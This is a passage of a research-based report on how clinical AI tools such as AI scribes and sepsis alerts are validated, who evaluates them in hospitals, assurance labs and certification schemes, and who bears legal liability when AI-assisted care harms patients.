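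The reviewers' standard also changes the result. Fox and colleagues had AI reviewers check possible errors in 565 notes from three commercial scribes. When the reviewers were told to reject any error they could reasonably explain away, 31.3% of the notes had at least one confirmed failure. Two of the scribes recorded physical examinations for telephone consultations. On a sample of the notes, changing only the instruction, from strict to lenient, raised the share of possible errors that the reviewers confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%.

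A physician on the research team upheld 20 of 21 confirmed errors, which suggests that the strict count contained few false alarms. But the physician also considered all nine rejected errors they reviewed to be genuine. The 31.3% is therefore better read as the result of one strict standard than as the failure rate of AI scribes. A hospital can compare two vendors' error rates only if the same reviewers applied the same rules to both.

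Adding more graders does not always solve this. Clinicians who disagree about whether a note records the emergency advice can settle it by looking again, but whether a note is detailed enough is partly a matter of opinion. For such criteria, Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend reporting the range of clinicians' views and showing where the judge falls within it. Averaging those views into one score would hide the disagreement.

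### Evidence from live use

The Kenyan trial described earlier followed patients to see whether an LLM's advice helped them. Studies of AI scribes in live use have tended to rely on doctors' reports instead. Fox and colleagues cite a randomised trial of two scribes that covered 48,349 visits but used a survey to identify errors, without checking the notes. In a smaller pilot, physicians reviewed 356 of their own AI-drafted notes and reported accidental omissions in 18%. Because they had been present at the visits, they could notice what was missing, but they could also have forgotten some of it themselves.

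Long-term evidence is rarer. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues cite an analysis of evaluations of agentic AI (systems that carry out several steps on their own), which found that 83% measured technical correctness and only 5% examined behaviour over time. They also interviewed 20 developers, clinicians and researchers, who described systems that companies advertised as autonomous but that worked under almost complete human oversight.

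### Staged autonomy

Some researchers propose giving a system more freedom only as evidence about it accumulates. Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026), in *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI*, describe three levels:

| Level | What the system may do | What it needs first |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Monitoring | Point out discrepancies and suspicious cases to staff | – |
| 2. Recommendation | Suggest actions or draft text, all of which a person reviews | Confirmed reliability at level 1 |
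| 3. Limited action | Act directly in a few defined situations, under continued supervision | Convincing evidence of safe and stable behaviour |

A scribe whose notes a doctor signs is at level 2. Moving it to level 3 might mean letting it file notes of routine visits without a signature. The levels do not specify how much evidence is enough. If clinicians check 300 notes and find no serious omissions, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 notes with no serious omissions. Even at 0.1%, a product that writes a million notes a week would produce 1,000 seriously incomplete ones.

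Those notes need to be checked against a recording or transcript. Even a million doctors' signatures would not show that the notes are accurate, because a busy doctor may sign a note without noticing that the chest-pain advice is missing. An update to the underlying model also weakens the evidence collected so far. A hospital that lets a scribe file notes without a doctor's review therefore needs to know when the vendor changes the model, and to be able to restore that review until someone has tested the new version.

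## Which experts are needed to validate clinical AI, and who does the work now?

Validating a sepsis alert or an AI scribe takes more kinds of knowledge than one person usually has. It requires deciding what counts as sepsis or as a serious omission from a note, checking that the live record system supplies the same data as the archive, and watching what nurses do when the alert appears.

### A proposal from 2020

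Quinn, Senadeera and colleagues (2020), in *Trust and Medical AI*, proposed that health systems train and accredit three groups of experts: developers, validators and operational staff. The idea came from banking, where the consultancy McKinsey had discussed the need for the same three groups in its 2019 advice to banks on managing the risks of their algorithms.

Quinn and colleagues group the challenges as conceptual, technical and humanistic. The conceptual challenge is to find a problem that AI can solve with the available data. For example, a model cannot match the standard of human experts if the experts disagree about what the disease is.

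Technical challenges include scarce or incomplete data and the many settings developers must choose. For example, someone building a model to read brain-wave recordings has to pick the sampling rate, the length of each segment and the number of layers in the network. These choices all affect the results, and there is no general rule for making them.

Humanistic challenges concern patients' values and rights. A system might rank a treatment that extends life above one that reduces suffering when the patient would choose the reverse, and a doctor who relies on the ranking might never ask her which she prefers.

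| Group | Main work | Preparation in the short term | Preparation in the long term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Choose a suitable problem and build the model | Joint research by computer scientists and medical experts | Degrees in digital medicine that combine computer science, health science and ethics |
| Validators | Test the model and audit it in use | Peer review by several disciplines; randomised trials that measure patients' outcomes | Institutions with the power to audit AI as strictly as drugs |
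| Operational staff | Run the tool, use it and explain it to patients | Workshops on AI and its ethics | AI in professional curricula; specialist "digital doctors" and "digital nurses" |

The digital doctors and nurses would explain a tool's predictions and limits to patients, find out what patients want, and work with developers and validators when a hospital introduces new software. Quinn and colleagues argue for this scheme but offer no evidence that accredited validators would catch more errors than unaccredited people with similar skills.

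### What has aged and what has held

One of their premises, that AI systems could not reason as physicians can, is now outdated. They compared machine learning to a signal translator, which might turn a medical record into a number or an image into the position of a tumour. They thought software that could connect several facts with a larger body of knowledge was far from practical use.

LLMs now do this routinely, and in the tests described earlier, OpenAI's o3 diagnosed complex cases far more accurately than doctors. The model may reach its answers differently from a doctor, but hospitals can no longer assume those answers will be worse.

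Quinn and colleagues wanted every study to start from a falsifiable hypothesis that states the model's architecture, training data and purpose. But a hospital that buys an LLM product often knows little about its architecture or training data, and staff may use it for purposes that nobody has tested. Validators cannot review how the product was made, so they have to test how it behaves on each task.

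Some of the technical work has also moved from hospitals to vendors. ASTP/ONC, the US government's office for health information technology, found that 80% of the hospitals using predictive AI in 2024 had models from the company that supplied their electronic health record system. The vendor designs these models, but hospital staff still have to choose an alert threshold and notice when the vendor updates the model.

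Quinn and colleagues also put some hope in interpretable models and in staff trained to interpret them. But in the experiments described earlier, explanations did little to protect clinicians from wrong advice, and the Lahore doctors misled by flawed advice had all taken a course on AI.

Their conceptual warnings have held up much better. They pointed out that an analyst who does not understand overfitting or data leakage may conclude that a model works when it doesn't, and that a model can reproduce errors in its training data. The original Epic Sepsis Model had both kinds of problem because of how it used billing codes and antibiotic orders. Their point about missing standards also applies to LLMs, since the three urologists could not agree on which AI flags were meaningful.

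### The skills that validation needs

Quinn and colleagues say that validators need to understand the technical details of AI. Technical knowledge is enough for only part of the work, as errors described in earlier sections show.

| Skill | Question for the validators | An error that can pass without it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | Does the label describe the disease, and are these the right patients? | A sepsis model learns to predict billing codes |
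| Statistics | How accurate is the tool, and how certain is that figure? | Six correct results out of six pass as proof of 100% sensitivity |
| Machine learning | Has the model learned the disease or something that accompanies it? | Antibiotic orders tell the model that a doctor already suspects sepsis |
| Data engineering | Does the live system supply the same data as the test did? | A change of image format makes the model call every kidney obstructed |
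| Human factors (how people use equipment) | What do staff do with the output? | Readers find fewer of the cancers that the software has not marked |
| Safety engineering | How could a failure reach a patient, and what would stop it? | A clinic drops the radiologist's check without asking what it used to catch |
| Ethics | Who bears the errors, and whose values does the tool build in? | A model treats healthcare costs as a measure of need, so Black patients must be sicker to get help |
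| Patients' experience | Does the tool serve what patients care about? | A ranking of treatments ignores a patient's wish to avoid pain |

One person can cover several rows, and a simple tool may not need all of them. Quinn and colleagues place patient advocates and ethicists in the developers' group. Validators need them too, because a company may have consulted patients who differ from the hospital's, or ignored what those patients said.

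An example from Quinn and colleagues shows how an error can go unnoticed when a validation team lacks one skill. A researcher trains a neural network on recordings of coughs from people in hospital with pneumonia, and hopes to use it to screen people in the community. Suppose a data engineer, a machine-learning specialist and a statistician validate the model without a clinician. The engineer confirms that phones in GP surgeries record sound in the right format. The machine-learning specialist confirms that no patient appears in both the training data and the test data. The statistician finds that the model flags 90 of 100 hospital patients with pneumonia. All three have done their jobs properly, and the model passes validation.

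A GP would have asked about the patients missing from the data, because many people with pneumonia never become ill enough to go into hospital. Suppose 20 of every 100 cases in the community are severe and 80 are mild, and the model catches 90% of the severe cases but only 40% of the mild ones. It would find 18 severe cases and 32 mild ones, so its sensitivity across all cases would be 50%, instead of the 90% it achieves on severe cases.

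Further analysis of the hospital recordings could not reveal this, because they include no mild cases. A test at a second hospital would repeat the mistake if it also used inpatients. A silent trial in GP surgeries could expose the problem, but only if doctors also examined some of the people the model had cleared. A team without a clinician might not think to do that.

### Training and posts that exist

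Some of these skills already have a home in hospitals, though usually in posts that predate the current tools.

- **Clinical safety officers.** NHS standards in England require the makers of health software, and the organisations that install it, to appoint one. The officer is a registered clinician with training in risk management who keeps a record of hazards and of the measures against them. This covers safety engineering, but an officer need not know how to check a model's calibration.
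- **Medical physicists.** They test scanners and radiotherapy machines before anyone uses them on patients, and again after repairs and upgrades. The same habits suit software that reads images. They are less help with a sepsis alert, whose inputs come from nurses' and doctors' records.
- **Clinical informaticians.** American physicians have been able to gain board certification in clinical informatics since 2013. The field deals with health records, data standards and decision support, so it overlaps with data engineering and human factors.
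- **Clinical AI fellows.** An NHS fellowship that began in 2022 gives clinicians part of each week for a year to work on AI projects while they continue to see patients. It produces people who can talk to both engineers and ward staff, but only in small numbers.

None of these is quite the accredited validator that Quinn and colleagues had in mind, and a hospital that wants every skill in the table has to put together a team.

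Training for other clinicians is less settled, and medical schools differ in what they teach about AI. Health Education England, then the NHS body responsible for training staff, interviewed people about what affects clinicians' confidence in AI. Interviewees said most healthcare workers did not know enough to ask meaningful questions about a model, such as how its uncertainty is shown or whether it flags unusual cases. They expected specialists to be sceptical of AI advice and junior staff to accept it too readily. These are opinions, but the mammogram experiment described earlier supports the one about junior staff.

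### Does every clinician need to appraise AI?

The case for teaching everyone is that clinicians are often the last people who can stop a bad recommendation, and some of what they need to know depends on the patient. Health Education England gives the example of a tool that classifies skin lesions as cancerous or benign from a photograph. A GP gets a "benign" result for a patient with strong risk factors for skin cancer. She can be fairly reassured if the tool took those risk factors into account. If it used only the photograph, she has information the tool lacked and should consider a referral.

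The report suggests treating such output like a letter from an outside specialist, who also sees only part of the patient's history. This is practical because it builds on something clinicians already do. They would need to know what information the tool uses, which a hospital could state in a line or two beside the result.

Training clinicians does not remove the need for someone else to validate a model. Even a well-trained nurse cannot work out a model's sensitivity from the alerts she sees. A course can teach her what positive predictive value means, but other people have to measure it for the model she uses.

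In laboratory medicine, doctors rely on others to test the equipment. The laboratory tests the machine that measures potassium before reporting any results, and inspectors check the laboratory. Doctors learn when to doubt a result, for example when blood cells have burst in the tube and released their potassium.

*Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, a 2026 review, assigns responsibilities for AI along similar lines. Developers are responsible for training data, design and safe updates, and institutions for purchasing, local validation and monitoring. Clinicians interpret the output in context and decide on care. Nobody should expect patients to detect faults. Training supplies only competence, but the review adds that a clinician also needs enough time, information and authority, and a workable alternative to the tool, for her control over it to be meaningful.

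The institutions that clinicians rely on may not do their part. *Workplace Policy Awareness, Training, and Supervisory Support*, a 2026 study of nurses' use of generative AI, warns that without a workplace policy, formal training or support, the risks pass from the institution to the nurses. They then have to judge the tool's accuracy, protect patients' information and answer for mistakes on their own.

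It is therefore better for specialists to validate tools and for every clinician to learn enough to use the results. Clinicians need to know what data a particular tool uses, which patients it suits and how often its alerts are correct, and they need to be able to ask when the hospital last measured this. A hospital that cannot answer has given its staff little reason to trust the tool, and general AI literacy will not make up for that.

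### Who evaluates tools in American hospitals?

The best evidence on whether institutions evaluate the AI they use comes from an annual survey by the American Hospital Association. In 2024, according to ASTP/ONC, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI within their health records. Of those, 82% had evaluated at least a few of their models for accuracy on data from their own hospital or health system, and 74% for bias. Only 71% had evaluated all or most of their models for accuracy, and 57% for bias.

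Other figures from the same survey are lower, mainly because they cover a different year and were counted differently. Paige Nong and colleagues reported in January 2025 that 61% of hospitals evaluated their predictive models for accuracy and 44% for bias, as summarised in the University of Minnesota's *Hospital use of AI tools analyzed for accuracy and biases*.

| Survey year | Analysis | Accuracy: any models | Accuracy: all or most | Bias: any models | Bias: all or most |
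|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Nong and colleagues | – | 61% | – | 44% |
| 2023 | ASTP/ONC | 80% | 63% | 73% | 44% |
| 2024 | ASTP/ONC | 82% | 71% | 74% | 57% |

Nong and colleagues used answers from 2023, and their figures nearly match the share of hospitals that had evaluated all or most of their models that year. Comparing 61% with 82% would therefore exaggerate the change over one year. The share of hospitals evaluating any models for accuracy rose by only two percentage points, and the main improvement was in how many of their models hospitals evaluated.

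Even the 2024 figures depend on which hospitals researchers count. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reports that 66% of the hospitals it counted evaluated most or all of their models for accuracy, and 53% did so for bias. These figures are lower, probably because the study included hospitals whose models ran outside the health record.

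In the survey, 82% of hospitals had evaluated some models for accuracy and 15% answered "don't know", which leaves about 3% that said they had evaluated none. For bias, 21% answered "don't know". The survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology, usually the chief information officer. If that person doesn't know whether anyone has tested the models for bias, the doctors who use them probably don't either.

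The survey also asked who was accountable for evaluating models, and hospitals could choose several answers.

| Accountable for evaluation | Share of hospitals, 2024 |
|---|---|
| A committee or task force for predictive AI | 66% |
| Division or department leaders | 60% |
| A clinical decision support committee or similar | 56% |
| A designated senior executive | 55% |
| IT staff | 41% |
| None of these | 3% |

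A committee can bring together many of the skills that validation needs, but the committee accountable for an evaluation may not be the group that carries it out. If it meets only once a month, it may simply read the vendor's figures. IT staff may also do more of the work than their low figure in the survey suggests, since an analyst might do all the calculations for a committee that is accountable for them. The survey's list of answers left out statisticians, data scientists, safety officers and patients, so we cannot tell from it whether the people who judge these tools have the right skills.

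Nearly three quarters of hospitals named more than one accountable party, and 58% named at least three. ASTP/ONC compares this with the "three lines of defence" in financial services, where front-line staff, risk managers and internal auditors each check a model. The comparison holds only if each party has a distinct job. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* describes the alternative, in which everyone assumes someone else will catch the error.

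Even teaching hospitals differ in how they evaluate clinical AI. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* cites interviews at academic medical centres that found three patterns of evaluation: "well-defined", "emerging" and "interpersonal". Each centre's resources influenced which pattern it followed.

The survey has other limits. About half of the hospitals responded in 2024, and they reported on themselves. The survey also set no minimum standard for how thorough an evaluation had to be, so a silent trial over thousands of hospital stays and a few hours of spreadsheet analysis would both count.

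### Newer figures

Hospitals have adopted generative AI, which includes LLMs and scribes, faster than researchers have measured how hospitals test it. In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) analysed the 2025 survey and found that 81% of hospitals used some form of AI, 77% generative AI and 69% predictive AI. Scribes were the most common application, at 73%. The survey's questions had changed since 2024, so the slightly lower figure for predictive AI than in 2024 does not show a decline. The paper does not report how many hospitals evaluated their tools, so the latest national figures on evaluation are from 2024.

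Everson and colleagues found that 32.6% of hospitals with predictive models did none of the following for most of their models: test for accuracy, test for bias, or monitor after launch. Many of these hospitals were slow to adopt generative AI, but 28% already had it in 2024. The published percentages imply that those that did made up about 23% of all hospitals using both kinds of AI. A hospital that does not regularly test a risk score, for which standard measures exist, is unlikely to be checking its AI scribe's notes for missing advice.

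In a survey described in *CCM and KLAS Research Report* (Pennic, 2026), 93% of health systems had deployed AI, but fewer than half had a dedicated data environment for testing it.

### The gap between hospitals

Evaluation is much less common at independent hospitals than at those in a larger system. The last three rows of this table, from ASTP/ONC's 2024 data, include only hospitals that used predictive AI.

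| | Independent hospitals | Hospitals in a system |
|---|---|---|
| Used predictive AI | 37% | 86% |
| Tested all or most models for accuracy | 41% | 76% |
| Tested all or most models for bias | 31% | 62% |
| Monitored all or most models after launch | 38% | 62% |

The gap in accuracy testing between hospitals in a system and independent hospitals grew from 2023 to 2024. The share testing for accuracy rose from 66% to 76% among system hospitals and went from 44% to 41% among independent ones, so the national improvement came from system hospitals.

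Patients are about as likely to encounter largely untested predictive AI at an independent hospital as at one in a system, even though fewer independent hospitals use it. Of every 100 independent hospitals, 37 used predictive AI and about 15 tested most of it for accuracy, which leaves 22 that used it without such testing or did not know. Of every 100 hospitals in a system, 86 used it and about 65 tested most of it, which leaves 21. Patients at independent hospitals are also much less likely to benefit from a tested tool.

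Money partly explains which hospitals evaluate their models locally. Healthcare Dive reports that in Nong and colleagues' study, local evaluation was more common at hospitals that had high operating margins, belonged to a health system or developed their own models. Nong said that many better-funded hospitals can design models for their own patients, while hospitals with fewer resources buy them "off the shelf". The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* lists other reasons the researchers suggested for not evaluating models, including a lack of technical staff, no financial reward for testing and a belief that nobody requires it.

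A hospital's size seems to matter less for whether it tests its models than whether it belongs to a system. Among hospitals that used predictive AI, 65% of small ones and 74% of large ones tested most of their models for accuracy. That gap is 9 percentage points, compared with 35 between independent hospitals and those in a system. These comparisons do not adjust for other differences between hospitals, but they fit the idea that one team of experts can serve many hospitals, including small ones that could not employ such a team themselves.

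Shared evaluation can miss differences between hospitals. The survey counted tests on data from "your hospital or health system", so a hospital could answer yes because its head office had tested the model on patients pooled from 20 sites, which falls short of local validation. Epic's newer sepsis model needed very different alert thresholds at different health systems, and hospitals within one system can differ too.

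Hospitals that build their own models test them locally, but the testers may be the developers or their colleagues. In 2024, half of the hospitals using predictive AI had at least one model of their own. The higher testing rates at such hospitals are encouraging for accuracy on local patients, but do not show that the testers were independent.

Whether hospitals test a model also depends on what they use it for. Healthcare Dive reports that hospitals were more likely to evaluate models locally if they used them to predict the course of inpatients' illnesses than if they used them for outpatient follow-up or billing. Hospitals may consider outpatient and billing uses less risky, but the algorithm that underestimated Black patients' needs was used to choose people for extra care outside hospital.

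### Help from outside

A small hospital may have too few patients to validate a tool, even if it can afford the experts. American "critical access" hospitals are remote and have at most about 25 beds. If one of them admits 1,000 patients a year and 4% have sepsis, it sees 40 cases a year and would need more than 12 years to collect 500 cases. Thirteen similar hospitals could do it in one year by pooling their data, but someone would have to coordinate the work.

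The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a non-profit group of health systems and technology companies, tried to have independent laboratories test AI products. Reader (2024) reported in March that CHAI planned to help set up these "assurance labs" by the end of that summer. CHAI's members then included Google, Microsoft, Johns Hopkins University and the Mayo Clinic, and the head of the FDA supported the effort.

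Critics saw conflicts of interest in AI assurance labs. Start-ups and their investors feared that the labs would unfairly benefit the organisations that ran them. A university hospital that develops its own AI, for example, would be inspecting a competitor's product. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs* adds that labs at academic medical centres raised intellectual property problems. House Republicans objected to labs that charged fees, according to Healthcare IT News' *Republicans want changes from HHS on AI assurance labs*.

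The other conflict concerned the government. An industry group, the AI Healthcare Working Group (2024), complained that federal officials were involved in CHAI's board while the government was deciding how to oversee AI. After the change of administration, the US health department made a similar complaint. In October 2025 its deputy secretary, Jim O'Neill, and the head of the FDA, Marty Makary, wrote in *Harnessing AI to make America healthy again* (Washington Examiner) that they would not make taxpayers fund assurance labs. *Trump administration seeks to sideline healthcare AI coalition* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that O'Neill also called CHAI a potential "cartel" that could pressure start-ups to join. By October 2025, CHAI had certified two labs.

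CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, replied that the coalition was a convener, not a regulator. He said it brings together hospitals, patient advocates and others to agree on good practice, according to Periop Leader (2025). He also pointed out that its 3,000 members included start-ups and smaller providers (KFF Health News, *HHS Declares Coalition For Health AI Won’t Squeeze Out The Startups*).

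The coalition's broad membership is a fair answer to the charge that a few large companies control it, although that depends on how much influence the small members have. Broad membership does not answer the objection that a lab the coalition certifies has a reason to please the vendors that pay it for each test. This conflict could shrink if hospitals paid for the tests jointly, labs published every result, including failures, and no lab tested a product that competed with its owner's. Critics rarely say who should do the testing instead. Without such labs, a hospital with no experts of its own depends on figures from the vendor, whose conflict of interest is greater than any lab's.

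CHAI has since scrapped the labs and put its effort into guidance. In June 2025 the Joint Commission (2025), which sets standards for American healthcare organisations and accredits them, announced a partnership with CHAI. *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, by Yoo, Ratican and colleagues, explains that their first guidance, released that September, is not binding. The guidance covers governance, privacy, data security, safety event reporting, and risk and bias assessment. According to 24x7, it recommends that hospitals have policies for local validation and monitoring. Digital Health Insights (2025) reports that it also recommends both training on specific tools and general AI literacy, which fits the division of work between specialists and other clinicians.

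A voluntary certification followed in June 2026. Organisations earn it by demonstrating good data management, efforts to reduce risk and bias, monitoring, and staff training (Olsen, 2026, *Can certification help solve healthcare’s AI governance gap?*). The law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman notes that the scheme does not evaluate individual AI products. The certificate therefore does not show that a hospital's sepsis alert works well, though a certified hospital should have a process for finding out if it works badly.

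The Joint Commission says it designed its AI certification scheme for small rural clinics as well as large systems. The first organisation to earn the certification was Hackensack Meridian Health, a New Jersey health system that had been refining its AI governance for years (Hughes, 2026, *Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission’s responsible health AI certification*). Other early certificates may well go to well-prepared systems too. A list of governance requirements helps a hospital that has the staff to act on it, but an independent hospital with no statistician would learn what it lacks and still have to find someone to do the tests.

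URAC, another accrediting organisation, gave its first healthcare AI accreditations to three companies in August 2026 (Pennic, 2026, *URAC Awards First Health Care Artificial Intelligence Accreditations*). In the same month ECRI, a patient-safety non-profit, opened its problem-reporting network to AI errors (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). The network could especially help small hospitals, because a fault that each of them sees once a year might show up as a pattern across hundreds. But staff can report only the errors they notice, so the network will probably receive more reports of false alarms than of missed cases.

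## Who is responsible when an AI-assisted decision harms a patient?

An endocrinologist scanning a patient's thyroid sees a lump that she takes for a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious of cancer. Toro-Tobon (2026) uses this example in *Clinician in the loop* to show that things can go badly for the doctor whether she follows the tool or overrides it.

| | The tool is right | The tool is wrong |
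|---|---|---|
| She follows it | A biopsy finds the cancer | The patient has a needless biopsy and, if it causes harm, may say she relied on the tool uncritically |
| She overrides it | The cancer goes untreated, and the patient may say she ignored a warning | The patient avoids a needless biopsy |

A patient who sues for negligence generally has to prove that the clinician owed a duty of care, fell short of it and caused harm as a result. Two of the four cases involve no harm, so they are unlikely to lead to a claim even if the doctor was careless. In the other two, the court asks whether her decision was reasonable when she made it, so a wrong decision is not automatically negligent.

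### How negligence law treats AI advice

Courts have traditionally compared a doctor's conduct with what other doctors usually do. In England, under the *Bolam* test, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports what she did. The *Bolitho* case added that this opinion must withstand logical analysis.

By this standard, whether a treatment is usual matters more than whether software suggested it. In 2019 the legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen imagined a tool that recommends an unusual dose of chemotherapy. A doctor who follows the advice and harms the patient has departed from standard care, while a doctor who gives the usual dose instead has a defence, even if the tool was right. They warned that this could discourage doctors from following personalised advice.

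What counts as negligence changes as AI use becomes customary. Sánchez describes a transitional period, before AI becomes part of usual practice, when a doctor who works without it is not negligent for that reason alone. In a legal statement drafted for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce and published in July 2026, Lavy, Munden and colleagues consider when not using AI could be negligent. One of their examples, according to Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim*, is a radiologist who does not use an extremely effective tumour-detection system that was available at a reasonable cost. Overriding such a system without a good reason would presumably be hard to defend too.

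In *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), Clyde & Co expects *Bolam* to remain the main test, so the radiologist would have a defence if responsible colleagues also worked without the system and had logical reasons for doing so. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* argues that doctors are not obliged to use a tool just because it is more accurate on average. That seems right, since a model that does well in one hospital can do badly in another.

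Causation may be harder to prove than carelessness. If a patient says that her doctor should have consulted an LLM, someone has to establish what it would have answered. That is difficult because an LLM's answers vary, and the vendor may have replaced the version available at the time of treatment before the case reaches trial. NHS Resolution (2026), which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, advises organisations to record which tools they used, when, and in which version.

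### Clinicians as "liability sinks"

Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, argue that clinicians could draw liability away from the people who design, sell and install AI, as a heat sink draws heat away from a machine. They imagine a tool that recommends insulin for diabetes and is less accurate for patients from some ethnic backgrounds. The doctor has not seen the training data and does not know this. But English guidance says that a healthcare professional must take the final decision and may be legally accountable for it.

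The doctor is also the easiest person to sue. To win against the maker, a patient has to prove a defect in opaque software, which takes expensive experts. A claim about the doctor's conduct needs less evidence, and her employer is "vicariously liable", meaning it pays for an employee's negligence. She or her employer can ask the maker to contribute to the damages, but they too have to prove the defect, and the purchase contract may exclude such claims.

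For staff in NHS hospitals, blame is probably a greater risk than having to pay compensation. NHS Resolution's schemes cover negligence in NHS care even when employees use AI in ways their hospital has not approved, but they do not cover the defence of criminal charges for gross negligence. According to Clyde & Co, an NHS trust owes patients a duty of care that it cannot delegate, so it is unlikely to escape liability by blaming the software. But vicarious liability still requires a finding that the clinician was at fault, and her regulator can investigate her personally. Lawton and colleagues add that clinicians involved in errors can suffer depression or post-traumatic stress. Learning from the error helps some of them cope, but this is difficult if nobody can explain what the AI did.

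### The case for a responsible human

Holding clinicians responsible gives them a reason to check the tool's output and gives an injured patient someone to sue. If a doctor reasonably relied on a tool that turned out to be wrong, the claim against her fails. The patient would then have to sue the maker under product liability laws that may not cover software. Relieving clinicians of liability without changing those laws would leave more patients without compensation.

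This dispute is now political in Britain. The Medical Protection Society said in a June 2026 report that current law leaves clinicians "unfairly exposed", according to New Law Journal's *Medics ring alarm on hidden clinical negligence cost of AI*. JMW Solicitors warns in *AI in the NHS* that reform could dilute accountability and excuse negligent care. Both organisations have an interest in the outcome, since the Society defends doctors against claims and JMW acts for patients.

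The argument that liability makes clinicians check an AI tool's output assumes that they can find its errors. Fear of a claim may make the endocrinologist look at the scan again, but it does not help a nurse work out how many cases a sepsis alert misses. The Nigerian health workers described earlier struggled to tell an LLM's good suggestions from its bad ones. It is therefore fairer to hold clinicians responsible for what they can check, such as whether the output contradicts the scan in front of them, and to hold hospitals and makers responsible for the tool's general accuracy.

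### What mock jurors decide

In a 2025 experiment, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 members of the public to judge a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that 652 of them considered a missed brain bleed. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives these results for that case:

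| What participants read | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist worked without AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, with a figure for how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

With about 130 people in each group, the difference between 56% and 50% could easily be due to chance, but the rise to nearly 75% probably is not. Bernstein suggests that people assume AI is always right, which would explain why learning its error rates made them more sympathetic to the radiologist.

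How the radiologist used the AI also affected the verdict. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes a follow-up with 282 participants, in which the AI had again found a bleed that the radiologist missed. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* reports that participants were more likely to think he had met his duty of care if he had read the scan first without AI and then with it. Although this order protects the doctor, it may not be best for patients. In the trial of a specially instructed GPT-4 described earlier, doctors who saw the AI's opinion first did better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

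Two other experiments used the chemotherapy example. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) surveyed 2,000 American adults. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the study and added Germans, including physicians, because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. Every participant read that the treatment had harmed the patient, then rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was on a scale from 1 to 7. The table groups the average ratings by the dose the doctor gave.

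| Participants | Usual dose, as AI advised | Usual dose, against AI advice | Unusual dose, as AI advised | Unusual dose, against AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

In all four groups, doctors got higher ratings for a dose when the AI had recommended it. Giving the usual dose did not fully protect an American doctor who had rejected the AI's advice, contrary to what Price and colleagues had expected. Tobia and colleagues predicted that the legal incentive to follow AI would grow as its use spread. But among Americans, the AI's recommendation raised a doctor's rating by about 1.2 points in 2020 and only 0.4 in 2023. The two studies worded the question slightly differently and recruited participants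 through different companies, so the drop may not reflect a change in public opinion.

None of these participants heard opposing expert witnesses or argued the case with other jurors, and many real claims settle before trial. The ratings don't show that a doctor should follow the tool whenever she is in doubt. They measure how people judge her after a patient has been harmed, and following bad advice makes harm more likely.

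### Claims and complaints so far

Real cases are only beginning to appear. In September 2026 Daniel Sokol, a barrister and medical ethicist, wrote in *The BMJ* that NHS Resolution had received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor, according to Sánchez. Sokol also reported that the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, had received referrals about their misuse of AI.

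HSJ (2026), a health-service journal, obtained figures for these referrals in July. The GMC received eight complaints in 2025, closed six at the first stage and investigated two, one of which was still open. It received another six complaints, about five doctors, in the first half of 2026. The regulator for nurses and midwives had received five referrals since the start of 2025 and was fully investigating one.

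These are allegations rather than findings, and they do not show how often AI contributes to harm. Patients often do not know that a clinician used AI, and an error by the software can look like an ordinary misdiagnosis.

According to NHS Resolution's guidance of September 2026, no relevant case law has yet clarified the standard of care for AI-assisted treatment. Tacconelli and colleagues say they used an invented case because there are too few real ones. Doctors' formal requests for advice have also been rare in Canada, where *Legal and Ethical Challenges in Integrating AI Into Clinical Practice* found only 46 cases about AI in two years of calls to a legal helpline that serves about 95% of practising physicians. That period ended in February 2025, before much of the recent growth in AI use.

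### Sharing responsibility with hospitals and makers

Suppose a hospital had installed the Toronto kidney model described earlier without a silent trial, and infants had gone through unnecessary, painful tests. Their doctor could not have known that the image format was to blame. The hospital could have found the problem with a silent trial, and the maker could have programmed the software to reject the wrong format.

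English law already allows some of this responsibility to shift to the hospital or the vendor. A patient can sue the hospital for its own failures, such as poor staff training, and the hospital can negotiate a contract that makes the vendor cover losses. NHS Resolution advises hospitals to negotiate such contracts and to require vendors to hold enough insurance. A small GP practice buying a standard product will probably have less power to negotiate.

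Suing the maker directly is harder. Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness, but lawyers doubt that it covers software sold on its own. The law firm Clyde & Co thinks a scanner with built-in AI might count as a product, while a chatbot might not. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, plans to review the definition of a product.

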